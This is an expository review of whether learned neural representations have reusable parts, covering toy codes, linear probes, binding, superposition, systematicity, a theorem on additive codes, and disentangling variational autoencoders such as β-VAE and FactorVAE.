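# Compositional and part-whole structure in learned neural representations

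## What does it mean for a neural representation to have parts?

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and computes a new one. This new list is the layer's *representation* of the network's input, and the numbers in it are *activations*. Researchers who study compositional structure ask whether representations have reusable parts. For example, the representations of a red square and a red circle might share something that stands for red.

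Much of the interest in whether representations have parts comes from the number of possible combinations. If objects vary in ten properties, and each property can take ten values, there are ten billion combinations, and any realistic training set covers only a tiny fraction of them. A network with a reusable part for each value might need far fewer examples, because it could represent new combinations using parts it had already learned. *Compositional generalisation* is correct behaviour on combinations of familiar values that never occurred together in training.

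### Units, directions and probes

Suppose the world contains only four pictures: a red square, a red circle, a blue square and a blue circle. Colour and shape are the *factors*, meaning the properties that can vary, and red, blue, square and circle are their *values*. Here are three ways a layer could represent the four pictures.

| Picture | Code A | Code B | Code C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | (1, 1) | (0, 2) | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
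| Red circle | (1, −1) | (2, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
| Blue square | (−1, 1) | (−2, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
| Blue circle | (−1, −1) | (0, −2) | (0, 0, 0, 1) |

Each position in the list is a *unit*, or artificial neuron. In code A the first unit follows colour and the second follows shape. Each list can also be treated as a vector, a point in a space with one axis per unit. In this space, code B is code A turned by 45 degrees and stretched, so its first unit mixes colour and shape. That unit is positive for red circles, negative for blue squares and zero for the other two pictures. Colour now varies along a diagonal, and adding the two activations gives 2 for anything red and −2 for anything blue. A line like this diagonal is a *direction*, and a unit is a direction that runs along an axis. Some factors need more than one direction. A *subspace* is everything one can reach by combining several directions,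 such as a plane. Some language models need a plane for the days of the week, because they arrange the seven days in a circle. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects this and many other cases.

A *linear probe* also only adds up activations with fixed weights. A researcher freezes the network, collects its representations of many inputs whose colour is known, and fits weights W and an offset b so that Wh + b predicts the colour from the representation h. If the probe predicts colour accurately on new inputs, colour is *decodable*.

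A probe can decode colour from all three codes, and in code C it only has to add the first two units. Yet code C has no part for colour, because it is a lookup table with one entry per picture. In code A, going from the blue square to the red square adds (2, 0), and so does going from the blue circle to the red circle. In code B, both changes add (2, 2). In code C, the changes are (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1), which involve different units. If we fit a colour probe on three pictures and hold out the blue circle, the line midway between the red and blue examples puts the blue circle on the correct side in codes A and B. In code C, the blue circle switches on a unit that was zero throughout the fitting, so the probe has no learned weight for that unit and no basis for classifying the picture.

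Codes A and B are both *factorised*, meaning that each factor has its own unit, direction or subspace. They are also *additive*, because the vector for a red square is the sum of a vector for red and a vector for square. Only code A is *disentangled*, a stricter property meaning that each unit varies with only one factor.

### Binding, and parts inside wholes

If a picture contains two shapes and the layer adds their vectors, code A represents a red square with a blue circle as (1, 1) + (−1, −1) = (0, 0). It represents a blue square with a red circle as (−1, 1) + (1, −1), which is also (0, 0). A list of the properties present would also be the same for both scenes, since each contains red, blue, a square and a circle. Both the sum and the list lack *binding*, a record of which contents belong together. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) gives a similar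 example, in which a scene's vector is a duck vector plus a capybara vector. The sum is the same whether the duck is perched on the capybara or the capybara is perched on the duck.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) make this measurable in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*. Their "feature code" has one yes-or-no entry per property, and their "object code" has one per possible object. The two scenes above have the same feature code, (1, 1, 1, 1), but different object codes, (1, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 0). Binding information is what a representation reveals about the object code beyond what the feature code reveals. They tested DINOv2, a vision network that divides an image into patches and computes one vector per patch plus a summary vector for the whole image. The test images were artificial and contained 18 objects drawn from eight colours and eight shapes. The summary vector held about 42%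 of the binding information, and the full set of patch vectors held about 94%. A linear probe recovered under 1% from the summary vector, while a probe that could multiply pairs of activations recovered 38%.

The toy example shows why multiplication would help. Give code A a third unit that holds colour times shape. It is 1 for a red square and 1 for a blue circle, so the first scene totals 2, and the second totals −2. Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, found something similar in networks that they trained from scratch on artificial two-object scenes. A formula that only added one vector per value could predict which colours and shapes a scene contained, and failed on which objects it contained; once they let the formula multiply vectors too, it recovered the objects, including ones it had never seen. (Tensor products are an older and more general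 scheme for this kind of multiplication.)

A *part-whole hierarchy* is another kind of structure, in which a nostril belongs to a nose, the nose to a face, and the face to a person. A nose has its own size, position and parts, unlike the red of a square, which is a property that doesn't exist apart from the square. The same kind of part can also occur more than once. A photograph of two people may show four nostrils, and the representation has to keep each nostril with the right nose and each nose with the right face. This nested binding forms a tree, called the *parse tree* of the image, which differs from one photograph to the next even though the network's units and connections stay fixed. Capsule networks were designed as one attempt to deal with this difficulty.

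In principle a list of fixed length can hold a tree. Wattenberg and Viégas sketch one way: pick two random matrices M₁ and M₂, and represent any whole with parts c₁ and c₂ as M₁c₁ + M₂c₂. Say a face consists of a nose and a mouth, and the nose of a left and a right nostril. Substituting the nose into the face gives

face = M₁M₁(left nostril) + M₁M₂(right nostril) + M₂(mouth).

The chain of matrices in front of each part gives its place in the tree. Since M₁M₂ and M₂M₁ are generally different matrices, the second part of the first part stays distinct from the first part of the second. The scheme adds noise, which grows with the number of parts that share the list. The two authors show only that the scheme is possible, and suggest looking for it in real networks. Lee and colleagues' tables also contain a small warning. One study of the language model LLaMA 2 found consistent directions for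 gender, plurality and the step from a country to its capital, but did not find one for the relation between a part and its whole.

### The linear representation hypothesis and superposition

The *linear representation hypothesis* is the conjecture that trained networks broadly resemble codes A and B, in that each property (or "feature") has a direction and a representation is a sum of these directions, each scaled by how strongly its property is present. Most current work starts from the version in *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). The properties may be very complicated functions of the input; only the step from properties to activations has to be linear. One reason to expect this is that a typical layer begins by taking weighted sums, so it can pick out a property stored along a direction in a single step, while other storage schemes would need several.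 Word arithmetic, in which the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen", is famous but patchy evidence for the hypothesis. Lee and colleagues recount that one set of word vectors scored 75% on such analogies but under 30% on a larger collection.

The linear representation hypothesis is false if it is meant to cover every property. Some small recurrent networks, for instance, store a word's position in concentric shells. If it is meant to cover only some properties, it is nearly impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that a counterexample is not one of them. Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim tied to a particular model, layer, property and dataset. Their example is a network trained on records of the board game Othello, where linear probes for black and white pieces reached only 62–75% accuracy but probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached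 99%. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, is more critical. He trained a single vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks when added to its activations at four different strengths. He also trained a pair of vectors whose sum steers the model towards something unrelated to either. One can object that these vectors were optimised for the purpose and are not the network's own, but Hewitt replies that nobody has a good definition of "own". The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls the hypothesis a useful approximation in some settings, which seems about right.

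*Superposition* means storing more features than there are units by using overlapping directions. A space with n dimensions can hold at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to represent five features with two units. When all the features were usually active, it kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature active at strength 1 produces a false reading of about 0.31 on each neighbour and −0.81 on each of the other two. The network's next step sets negative numbers to zero, which removes the negative errors, and the positive errors are tolerable so long as features rarely occur together. If real networks do this,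 single units will appear to mix unrelated features even when the underlying code is perfectly factorised. This problem led to sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a representation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary.

How often neurons in real networks contribute to several features came into dispute in 2026. In August, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, still assumed that a neuron contributes to several features. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argued that researchers, Cammarata included, had misread the original evidence, and estimated that about 90% of neurons in one large language model have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. That figure depends on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges, but other results point the same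 way. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons provide as sparse a set of features as a sparse autoencoder does. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in roughly 1% or fewer of sampled cases. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion study to Cammarata's essay, concede that some neurons are mixed.

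All of these results concern the units inside a language model's layers. The network applies a non-linear function to each unit separately, which gives the axes a special status. The residual stream, the running vector that passes from layer to layer, has no such special axes. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, which would fit both camps' evidence.

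### Behaviour and representation

You can't tell from a network's test scores which of these structures it has. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, trace the confusion between behaviour and representation to a 1988 paper by the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn. Anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn explained this *systematicity* by structure in the mind's representations, but machine learning researchers took up their challenge by building tests of behaviour.

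A system can behave as if it had structured representations without having them. Psychologists once tested whether animals grasp "same" and "different" by having them match a pair of identical items to another identical pair. Some of the animals turned out to be responding to the overall amount of variety in the display. Something similar seems to have happened with SCAN, a benchmark in which networks translate commands like "jump opposite left and walk thrice" into sequences of actions. Vegner and colleagues cite work arguing that simple modelling tricks are enough to do well on it, without any structured representation.

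The reverse happened in another experiment they describe. A transformer (the architecture behind most language models) learned a task governed by a few hidden variables. Although a probe could read those variables from its activations, the transformer failed on new combinations of them. It succeeded only when the experimenters added a second network that took the decoded variables as input.

CLIP, a model trained to give matching vectors to images and their captions, is a more familiar case. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) reports a test on images full of green spheres and red cubes, where half the images also contained a red sphere. A linear classifier on CLIP's image vectors could detect the red sphere, even though every image contained red things and spheres, so the vectors carry some binding. Yet when CLIP matches images with captions,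 it mixes up which colour goes with which shape. Uselis and colleagues suspect that CLIP's rule for combining colour and shape varies from one combination to the next, much as in code C, so that the image and caption sides share no rule for unfamiliar objects.

On Fodor and Pylyshyn's view, a system that behaves systematically on a test that truly requires systematicity *must* have systematic representations. Vegner and colleagues say that a counterexample would be a theoretical breakthrough. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) prove a similar result for networks with linear readouts, under fairly strict conditions. In practice, it is hard to know whether a test really requires the ability it is meant to measure. When researchers revised COGS, a benchmark for translating sentences into logical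 formulas, they changed the format of the answers but not their meanings, and the same models did much better on new sentence structures.

### Decodable, separately stored, used

"The network represents colour" can therefore mean three things, and each needs its own evidence. The weakest claim is that colour is decodable. A successful probe establishes this, but probes can succeed for uninteresting reasons. Vegner and colleagues cite work in which probes recovered properties that were only random noise in the training data. A stronger claim is that colour is stored separately. A probe's accuracy on familiar pictures cannot establish this, because a probe would also succeed on code C. The evidence has to show that the component for red stays the same when the shape changes.

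The third claim is that the network uses the colour component to produce its output. A network with code A might have a final layer that only names shapes and gives the first unit, which encodes colour, a weight of zero. Colour would then be decodable and have its own unit, but removing it would not change the output. Detecting this requires altering the activation and observing the output, as causal tests do. Huang and colleagues state that their binding measurements do not include such a test. Use also does not imply separate storage. A network with code C has no part that stands for colour, yet it can name the colour of every picture it encodes if its first two units are connected to the word "red" and the other two to "blue".

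## Why should a good representation divide into reusable parts?

Code C's lack of parts does no harm when the task is to name the colours of four familiar pictures, but it becomes a problem for pictures that are not in its table. Several old arguments and a recent theorem support the idea that parts would help, but they don't all support the same kind of part.

### Counting and independence

A lookup table for ten properties with ten values each needs ten billion entries, while a code with one part per value needs 100 parts. An additive code needs slightly fewer, because adding a constant vector to every colour and subtracting it from every shape leaves all the sums unchanged. For k factors with n values each, there are 1 + k(n − 1) vectors to choose, or 91 here. Uselis and colleagues note in their paper on compositional generalisation that that many examples can be enough to cover every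 combination: one starting picture, plus one for each way of changing a single property.

The saving from reusing parts depends on each combination containing nothing beyond those parts. Red hair is a different colour from a red car, so a code that adds the same "red" vector to both will get at least one of them slightly wrong. The argument also concerns which code would need fewer units and less data, and a network with plenty of both may not need to save them.

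The neuroscientist Horace Barlow gave a statistical version of the argument, proposing that the brain recodes its input into statistically independent components, meaning that the value of one carries no information about the others. The probability of any combination is then the product of the probabilities of its parts. For ten components with ten possible values each, 100 stored probabilities can replace ten billion. A combination that occurs more often than the product predicts stands out as a coincidence worth learning about.

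But most properties of real objects are correlated. Bananas, for example, are usually yellow. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (2024) derives a weaker condition than independence for networks whose activations cannot fall below zero and which keep their total activity low. In such a network, the most efficient code gives each variable its own units as long as the variables' extreme values occur in every combination. Suppose that most large objects are bright but a few are dark, and that small objects come in both kinds. Then size and brightness get separate units, however strong the correlation. If large dark objects never occur, the guarantee no longer holds. Independent variables always meet the condition, so Barlow's case is a special case of this one. The result assumes that the network is under pressure to limit its activity, which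 is plausible for a brain but not for a network trained only to be accurate.

### Systematicity

Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument from systematicity, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), starts with how people understand language. They contrast learning a language with memorising an enormous phrase book. Someone with a phrase book could learn how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, but no native speaker has this gap. If "John loves the girl" were a single unstructured symbol, understanding it would not imply understanding "the girl loves John", just as understanding "rabbit" does not imply understanding "tree". If the two sentences have the same parts in different positions, we would expect someone who understands one to understand the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn apply the same reasoning to thoughts.

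The parts also need binding, which a plain sum of word vectors lacks. Including roles in the features, as in "John as agent" and "Mary as patient", only partly solves this. Fodor and Pylyshyn point out that the belief that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally would then have the same features as the belief that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary. More specific features, such as "agent of a loving of Mary", would distinguish the two, but we would soon need about as many features as there are sentences, which would make the code a lookup table again. Fodor and Pylyshyn cite an estimate that the number of well-formed twenty-word English sentences is comparable to the number of seconds in the history of the universe.

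Fodor and Pylyshyn were challenging the connectionists, who model the mind with neural networks. *Connectionism and the language of thought* summarises their challenge as a dilemma, which it argues rests on a misunderstanding. If networks only associate unstructured representations, they cannot explain much of cognition. If they contain structured representations, they merely implement a symbol system and add nothing to psychology. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, object to the premise that connectionists do without structure. Connectionists had made numerous attempts to build structured representations into networks, so structure could not be the main point of disagreement. Fodor and Pylyshyn had also conceded that a network can implement a Turing machine, and therefore any symbol system. Whether that counts as "mere" implementation matters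 to psychologists, but it matters much less to whether a trained network has parts, because a network that implements structured representations has them.

A bigger difficulty is that systematicity comes in degrees. Vegner and colleagues use a scale that Hadley proposed in 1994. A weakly systematic system can handle new combinations of familiar words if each word has already appeared in the same position. A quasi-systematic system can also do this inside embedded clauses. A strongly systematic system can handle familiar words in positions where they have never appeared before. A network with unrelated features for "John as subject" and "John as object" could be weakly systematic, because it has learned each feature separately. Only strong systematicity suggests that the network has a representation of John that it can reuse across positions.

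Even then, the argument is an inference to the best explanation. Fodor and Pylyshyn say there don't seem to be any other explanations, which is reasonable but doesn't prove theirs.

### Viewpoint

Hinton's argument concerns parts of objects. In *Some Demonstrations of the Effects of Structural Descriptions in Mental Imagery*, Hinton (1979) asked more than twenty people, many of them vision researchers, to imagine a wire-frame cube on a table. They then had to imagine it balanced on one corner, with the opposite corner directly above, and point to the other corners. Only one person got it right. Most pointed to four corners, often in a horizontal square halfway up. There are actually six, and they form a zigzag ring, alternately one third and two thirds of the way up.

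Hinton argues that people describe an object as a hierarchy of parts, each with its own top and bottom. When a cube tilts, its top tilts with it, so the description stays the same. In his account, the task is hard because it forces people to choose a new top, and so they need a completely different description, in which the cube is two tripods, one upside down, joined by a ring.

The advantage of such descriptions is easiest to see with a face. Suppose the centre of an upright face is at (10, 10) in an image and the mouth is three units below it, at (10, 7). If the head turns a quarter-turn clockwise, the mouth moves to (7, 10), which is to the left of the centre. Measured along the face's own axes, it is still three units below. More generally, let P(face) be the matrix that converts the face's own coordinates into the viewer's, let P(mouth) do the same for the mouth, and let R give the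 mouth's placement within the face. Then

P(mouth) = P(face) R.

Moving the camera multiplies P(face) and P(mouth) by the same matrix V. Since V P(mouth) = V P(face) R, the relation R between the face and the mouth doesn't change. A network that stored R could use it from every viewpoint instead of learning what a face looks like from each one separately.

This is exact only for rigid objects, and a mouth moves relative to the rest of the face. The psychological evidence is also weaker than later accounts suggest. *How to represent part-whole hierarchies in a neural network* (Hinton, 2021) cites the 1979 paper as strong evidence that people represent the relation between part and whole as a transformation between coordinate frames. But the 1979 paper describes informal demonstrations, and in it Hinton doubts that people use full coordinate systems. If they did, choosing a different origin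 should make an object look different, and he found no sign of this.

The demonstrations also show that each way of dividing the cube into parts hides some relations that another makes obvious. People who had learned to see the cube as two tripods and a ring, for example, often thought that the edges of the top tripod were steeper than those of the ring. In fact, each edge of that tripod is parallel to two edges of the ring.

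### A theorem about additive codes

Uselis and colleagues replace the inference to the best explanation with a proof, but the proof covers a narrower ability than understanding sentences. They consider a fixed encoder, which turns each image into a vector, and a linear readout for each factor. Gradient descent trains the readouts on some combinations of factor values. For k factors with two values each, they allow two kinds of training set. One is any set of 2ᵏ⁻¹ + 1 combinations, just over half of the total. The other is a starting combination plus the k combinations that differ from it in one factor. With ten factors, the training set is any 513 of the 1,024 combinations, or 11 chosen the second way.

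They impose three conditions. *Divisibility* means that every combination has a region of the vector space where the readouts would jointly output that combination. *Transferability* means that readouts trained on any allowed set classify all the combinations correctly. Transferability implies divisibility, but they list divisibility separately because it concerns capacity. *Stability* means that readouts trained on different allowed sets assign the same probabilities to every input.

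If all three hold, the code is additive, and the step between the two values of one factor is perpendicular to the step between the two values of any other. Codes A and B both qualify. In code B, the colour step (2, 2) is perpendicular to the shape step from circle to square, (−2, 2). The theorem therefore guarantees each factor a direction but not its own unit, so it does not support disentanglement in the strict sense.

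With two factors, the proof is short because both kinds of training set consist of any three of the four pictures. RS, RC, BS and BC are the vectors of the red square, red circle, blue square and blue circle. The proof uses the known result that gradient descent, with the usual classification loss, approaches the *maximum-margin* classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. Its weight vector w points along the shortest line between the two classes, where a class includes all the points between its examples. By convention, the nearest examples score +1 and −1, so this line is the vector 2w/‖w‖².

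Suppose we train the colour readout on RS, RC and BS. BS is the only blue example, so it must be the blue example nearest the boundary, and it scores exactly −1. Each of the four pictures is the only one of its colour in some training set, and the readout is the same for every set by stability. So both red pictures score exactly +1 and both blue pictures exactly −1, whatever their shape. By the same reasoning, the shape readout gives +1 to squares and −1 to circles.

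With the training set RS, RC and BS, the shortest line runs from BS to some point λRS + (1 − λ)RC, where λ is between 0 and 1. With RS, BS and BC, it runs to RS from some point γBS + (1 − γ)BC. Both lines equal 2w/‖w‖², so

λRS + (1 − λ)RC − BS = RS − γBS − (1 − γ)BC.

Now replace each vector with its shape score. The left side becomes 2λ − 2 and the right side becomes 2 − 2γ, so λ + γ = 2. Neither number can exceed 1, so both equal 1, and the shortest line runs straight from BS to RS. The same argument for circles gives

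RS − BS = RC − BC = 2w/‖w‖².

Changing blue to red therefore adds the same vector to a square as to a circle, which makes the code additive. Adding this colour vector does not change the shape score, so it is perpendicular to the shape readout's weights. The vector for changing shape is parallel to those weights, so the colour and shape vectors are perpendicular.

Conversely, if a code is additive with perpendicular steps, readouts trained on any allowed set will be correct and identical. Any set of more than half the combinations must include a pair that differs only in colour. Because the steps are perpendicular, no two points from different colour classes are closer together than that pair, so only one boundary is possible for the classifier.

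Additivity alone is not enough for a readout to generalise to unseen combinations. Suppose the blue square is at (0, 0), the red square at (2, 0), the blue circle at (2, 2) and the red circle at (4, 2). Going from blue to red always adds (2, 0), and going from square to circle always adds (2, 2), but these steps are not perpendicular. If we train a linear readout for colour without the blue circle, the maximum-margin boundary is the vertical line x = 1, which puts the blue circle on the red side. A readout trained on all four pictures would classify colour correctly, because subtracting the second coordinate from the first gives 0 for blue and 2 for red.

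### How many dimensions the parts need

Uselis and colleagues also prove, without assuming stability, that a representation needs at least as many dimensions as there are factors for linear readouts to classify every combination correctly. When each of k factors has two values, each readout draws one boundary, and together the boundaries must divide the space into at least 2ᵏ regions, one for each combination. Three straight lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, so two dimensions are too few for the eight combinations of three factors.

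The lower bound on the number of dimensions does not depend on how many values each factor has, because a factor's values can all lie along one line. Ten factors with ten values each could in principle fit into ten dimensions. If we also require each value's readout to give only two scores, one for a match and one for a mismatch, the minimum for k factors with n values each rises to 1 + k(n − 1), which is 91 in this example.

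The same counting applies to superposition, as in the pentagon Elhage and colleagues found when two units represent five features. Five lines divide a plane into at most 16 regions, but five on-off features have 32 combinations, so five linear readouts can decode at most half of them correctly. When features are rare, though, most of those combinations hardly ever occur.

### How much the theorem assumes

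The readout has to be restricted somehow, because a flexible enough one could memorise the right answers for any code that gives different pictures different vectors, including code C. But if the readout must be linear, the theorem applies only to the layer that feeds it, and earlier layers could be organised quite differently.

The fixed encoder is a more serious limitation. In practice, researchers train an encoder once, on one dataset, and it may already have been trained on every combination before anyone trains a readout. The theorem describes the code an encoder must have for readouts to generalise, but does not show whether training would produce such an encoder. The proof also covers only factors with two values. For factors with more values, the paper tests the natural extension on pretrained vision models, which only partly have the predicted structure.

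Exact stability is the strongest assumption, and the conclusion fails without it. If we move the blue circle in code A from (−1, −1) to (−1.5, −1), the maximum-margin readouts still get both the colour and the shape of the fourth picture right, whichever three we train on. But the step from blue to red is now (2, 0) for squares and (2.5, 0) for circles, so the code is not additive. Stability is the only assumption broken, since the colour boundary is at x = 0 if we hold out the blue circle and at x = −0.25 if we hold out the blue square. This code is still close to additive, but Uselis and colleagues show that with many values per factor, a code can allow perfect linear classification and be far from additive. They call exact stability an idealisation and leave approximate stability for future work. Until then, we can't use the theorem to work out how additive a network has to be if it generalises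 well but imperfectly.

### What additive codes cannot do

The theorem is about recovering the factors. In *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, Lippl and Stachenfeld (2025) studied what a network can learn to compute from them. They analysed kernel models, in which the representation is fixed and gradient descent trains only a linear readout. They assumed that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many components they share, so a red circle is as similar to a blue circle as it is to a red square.

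They proved that such a model responds to a new input by adding up one value for each component, and one for each combination of components that it saw in training. For an input with two components, the response during training is

f(a, b) = f₁(a) + f₂(b) + f₁₂(a, b).

The last term lets the model fit any training set. It is zero for pairs outside that set, so the response to a new pair is f₁(a) + f₂(b).

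A model that scores each unseen pair by adding a value for the first item to a value for the second cannot do some simple reasoning. Suppose that A, B and C are equivalent to one another, and so are D, E and F. The model sees some of the pairs and has to infer the rest, for instance that A matches C because both match B. Let a positive response mean "equivalent" and a negative one "not equivalent", and hold out the pairs AC, DF, AF and DC. The responses to AC and DF should be positive, so their sum, f₁(A) + f₂(C) + f₁(D) + f₂(F), should be positive. The responses to AF and DC should be negative, but they add up to the same four terms, so no choice of values can satisfy both. The model can still learn an ordering, such as that A ranks above C because A ranks above B and B above C, by giving each item a number and subtracting the second item's number from the first's.

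Even when an additive solution exists, the model may not find it. In one task, the model had to add two numbers between −4 and 4, after training on every pair that included a zero. Its answers to new pairs were too small by a constant factor,

m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S),

where p is how many numbers the model saw paired with all the others, and S is the share of the representation devoted to each single component. With p = 1 and S = 0.4, the remaining 0.2 encodes the specific pair, and m is two thirds. The model would answer 4 when the sum is 6. Gradient descent spreads the weights over everything available, so the pair-specific part of the representation learns some of the answer, and that share is lost on new pairs. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a *memorisation leak*. With p = 4, the factor rises to eight ninths.

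Biased training data caused a worse failure in another task, where each input had two features and a context that determined which feature gave the right category. A model could solve this task additively by learning a value for each pairing of context and feature. But Lippl and Stachenfeld held out every input whose first feature indicated category 2 and whose second indicated category 1. Always answering "1" in the first context and "2" in the second is then right for two thirds of the training inputs but wrong for all the held-out ones. Models scored either 100% or 0% on the held-out inputs, depending on the exact balance between single components and combinations in their representations.

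A perfectly factorised input does not prevent this, because later layers can undo the factorisation. Lippl and Stachenfeld passed such inputs through networks with random weights and found that full combinations made up more of the representation in deeper networks. In the limit of infinite depth, with a common type of unit, the network represents only full combinations, so it has turned a code like A into a code like C.

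Networks trained in the ordinary way showed similar failures. Lippl and Stachenfeld trained convolutional networks on pairs of handwritten digits, and residual networks and vision transformers on pairs of small photographs. On new pairs, the predicted sums were again too small, and larger training sets mostly reduced the error. On the biased version of the context task, all three types of network did worse than chance. The theory doesn't give numerical bounds for such networks or show that they must fail at transitive equivalence. Unlike a kernel model, they can change their representations during training.

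## Can a variational autoencoder learn one unit per factor without labels?

The theorem by Uselis and colleagues leaves open how an encoder would come to have an additive code, and it guarantees each factor only a direction. In 2017 and 2018, several groups wanted a network to learn to give each factor its own unit, as in code A, from images alone, without labels for the factors. They built on the *variational autoencoder*, or VAE, which Kingma and Welling (2013) introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*.

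### Encoder, noisy code, decoder

An autoencoder is a pair of networks. The *encoder* turns an image into a short list of numbers, its code, and the *decoder* rebuilds the image from the code. Training adjusts both networks to make the rebuilt image resemble the original. Training needs no labels because the rebuilt image is compared with the original.

In a VAE, the code is noisy. For each unit j, the encoder outputs a mean μⱼ and a spread σⱼ, and the decoder receives

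zⱼ = μⱼ + σⱼεⱼ,

where εⱼ is a fresh random number from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The encoder therefore gives each image x a probability distribution over codes, q(z | x). The noise in each unit is independent of the noise in the others. After training, researchers usually drop the noise and use the means as the representation.

Training maximises the average over all images of

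E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)).

The first term measures reconstruction, as the log probability that the decoder assigns to the original image, averaged over the noise. The second term subtracts a *KL divergence*, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another, which is zero only when they are identical. Here it measures how much the distribution of codes for one image differs from the *prior* p(z), a fixed distribution shared by all images. The usual prior gives each unit an independent standard normal distribution. The whole expression is called the *evidence lower bound* because it can never exceed the log probability of the image under the model.

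With these choices, the KL term for one image is

½ Σⱼ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − log σⱼ² − 1).

A unit with mean 0 and spread 1 adds nothing to this sum. If it has those values for every image, its output is pure noise and carries no information. A unit with mean 1 and spread 0.1 adds about 2.3 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, compare the units to noisy channels. To send more information through a unit, the encoder must move the means of different images further apart or reduce the noise, and both increase the KL term. Trained VAEs typically encode information in some units with little noise and leave the rest as pure noise, which the decoder ignores. Experimenters therefore don't need to know the number of factors in advance if they provide enough units.

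### β-VAE

Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, changed the objective by multiplying the KL term by a number β greater than 1:

E[log p(x | z)] − β KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)).

They reasoned that a code with little capacity has to be efficient. If the images come from independent factors, a prior with independent units should then favour one unit per factor.

To inspect a trained network, they changed one unit at a time and looked at the decoded images. On photographs of celebrities, with β = 250, they found separate units for head direction, emotion and hairstyle. In a plain VAE, the unit that turned the head also changed emotion and gender. On images of chairs, with β = 5, they found units for rotation, width and leg style. The decoder also drew an armchair on the round base of an office chair, a combination that does not occur in the dataset.

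Higgins and colleagues tested this on a dataset now called dSprites, which they made by drawing 737,280 small images, one for every combination of three shapes, 32 horizontal positions, 32 vertical positions, six sizes and 40 rotations. On a score they designed, β-VAE reached 99.23% and a plain VAE 61.58%, but Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, later found a model that scored 100% while ignoring rotation. β-VAE used two units for rotation instead of one, and these seemed to follow the cosine and sine of the angle. A single unit could not follow the angle without a jump somewhere, because an angle returns to its starting value after a full turn.

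The larger β also made the reconstructions blurrier. Values that were too low or too high produced codes that mixed the factors, and the best value depended on the dataset and the network, so β had to be tuned. Higgins and colleagues recommended choosing it with their score, which requires some labels, or by looking at the decoded images. Both methods rely on someone who already knows what the factors should look like.

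### Which part of the KL term helps?

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, showed that the KL term, averaged over the dataset, is a sum of three quantities:

average KL = I(x; z) + TC(z) + Σⱼ KL(q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ)).

Here q(z) is the distribution of codes over the whole dataset, and q(zⱼ) is the distribution of unit j alone. I(x; z) is the *mutual information* between images and codes, or how much a code reveals about which image it came from. The last term measures how far each unit, taken separately, departs from the prior. The middle term is the *total correlation*,

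TC(z) = KL(q(z) ‖ q(z₁)q(z₂)…q(z_d)),

which is zero when the units are statistically independent and grows as they become more predictable from one another.

We assume that the four pictures are equally common and that there is no noise. Code A then has a total correlation of zero, because knowing the first unit doesn't help us guess the second. In code B, if the first unit is 2, the second must be 0. Each unit alone has an entropy of 1.5 bits, but the pair has only 2 bits, so the total correlation is 3 − 2 = 1 bit. For code C, the lookup table, it is about 1.25 bits. A penalty on total correlation therefore favours code A over code B, although a linear probe works equally well on both.

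β-VAE multiplies all three quantities by β. That includes the mutual information, so it penalises the code for containing information about the image, and Kim and Mnih trace the loss of reconstruction quality to this. They and Chen and colleagues independently proposed to increase only the penalty on total correlation. Chen and colleagues' *β-TCVAE* multiplies that term by β and leaves the other two alone. Kim and Mnih's *FactorVAE* keeps the ordinary VAE objective and subtracts an extra γ TC(z). As *Variational Mutual Information Maximization Framework for VAE Latent Codes* (2020) points out, the two objectives are the same when γ = β − 1.

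The two methods differ in how they estimate the total correlation, which depends on the codes of the entire dataset and would take too long to compute exactly at every training step. Kim and Mnih take a batch of codes and shuffle each unit's values across the batch, which removes any dependence between units. They then train a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish real codes from shuffled ones. If D(z) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a code z is real, the average of log[D(z) / (1 − D(z))] over real codes approximates the total correlation. Chen and colleagues instead estimate the total correlation from each training batch with a weighted formula, which is biased but needs no second network.

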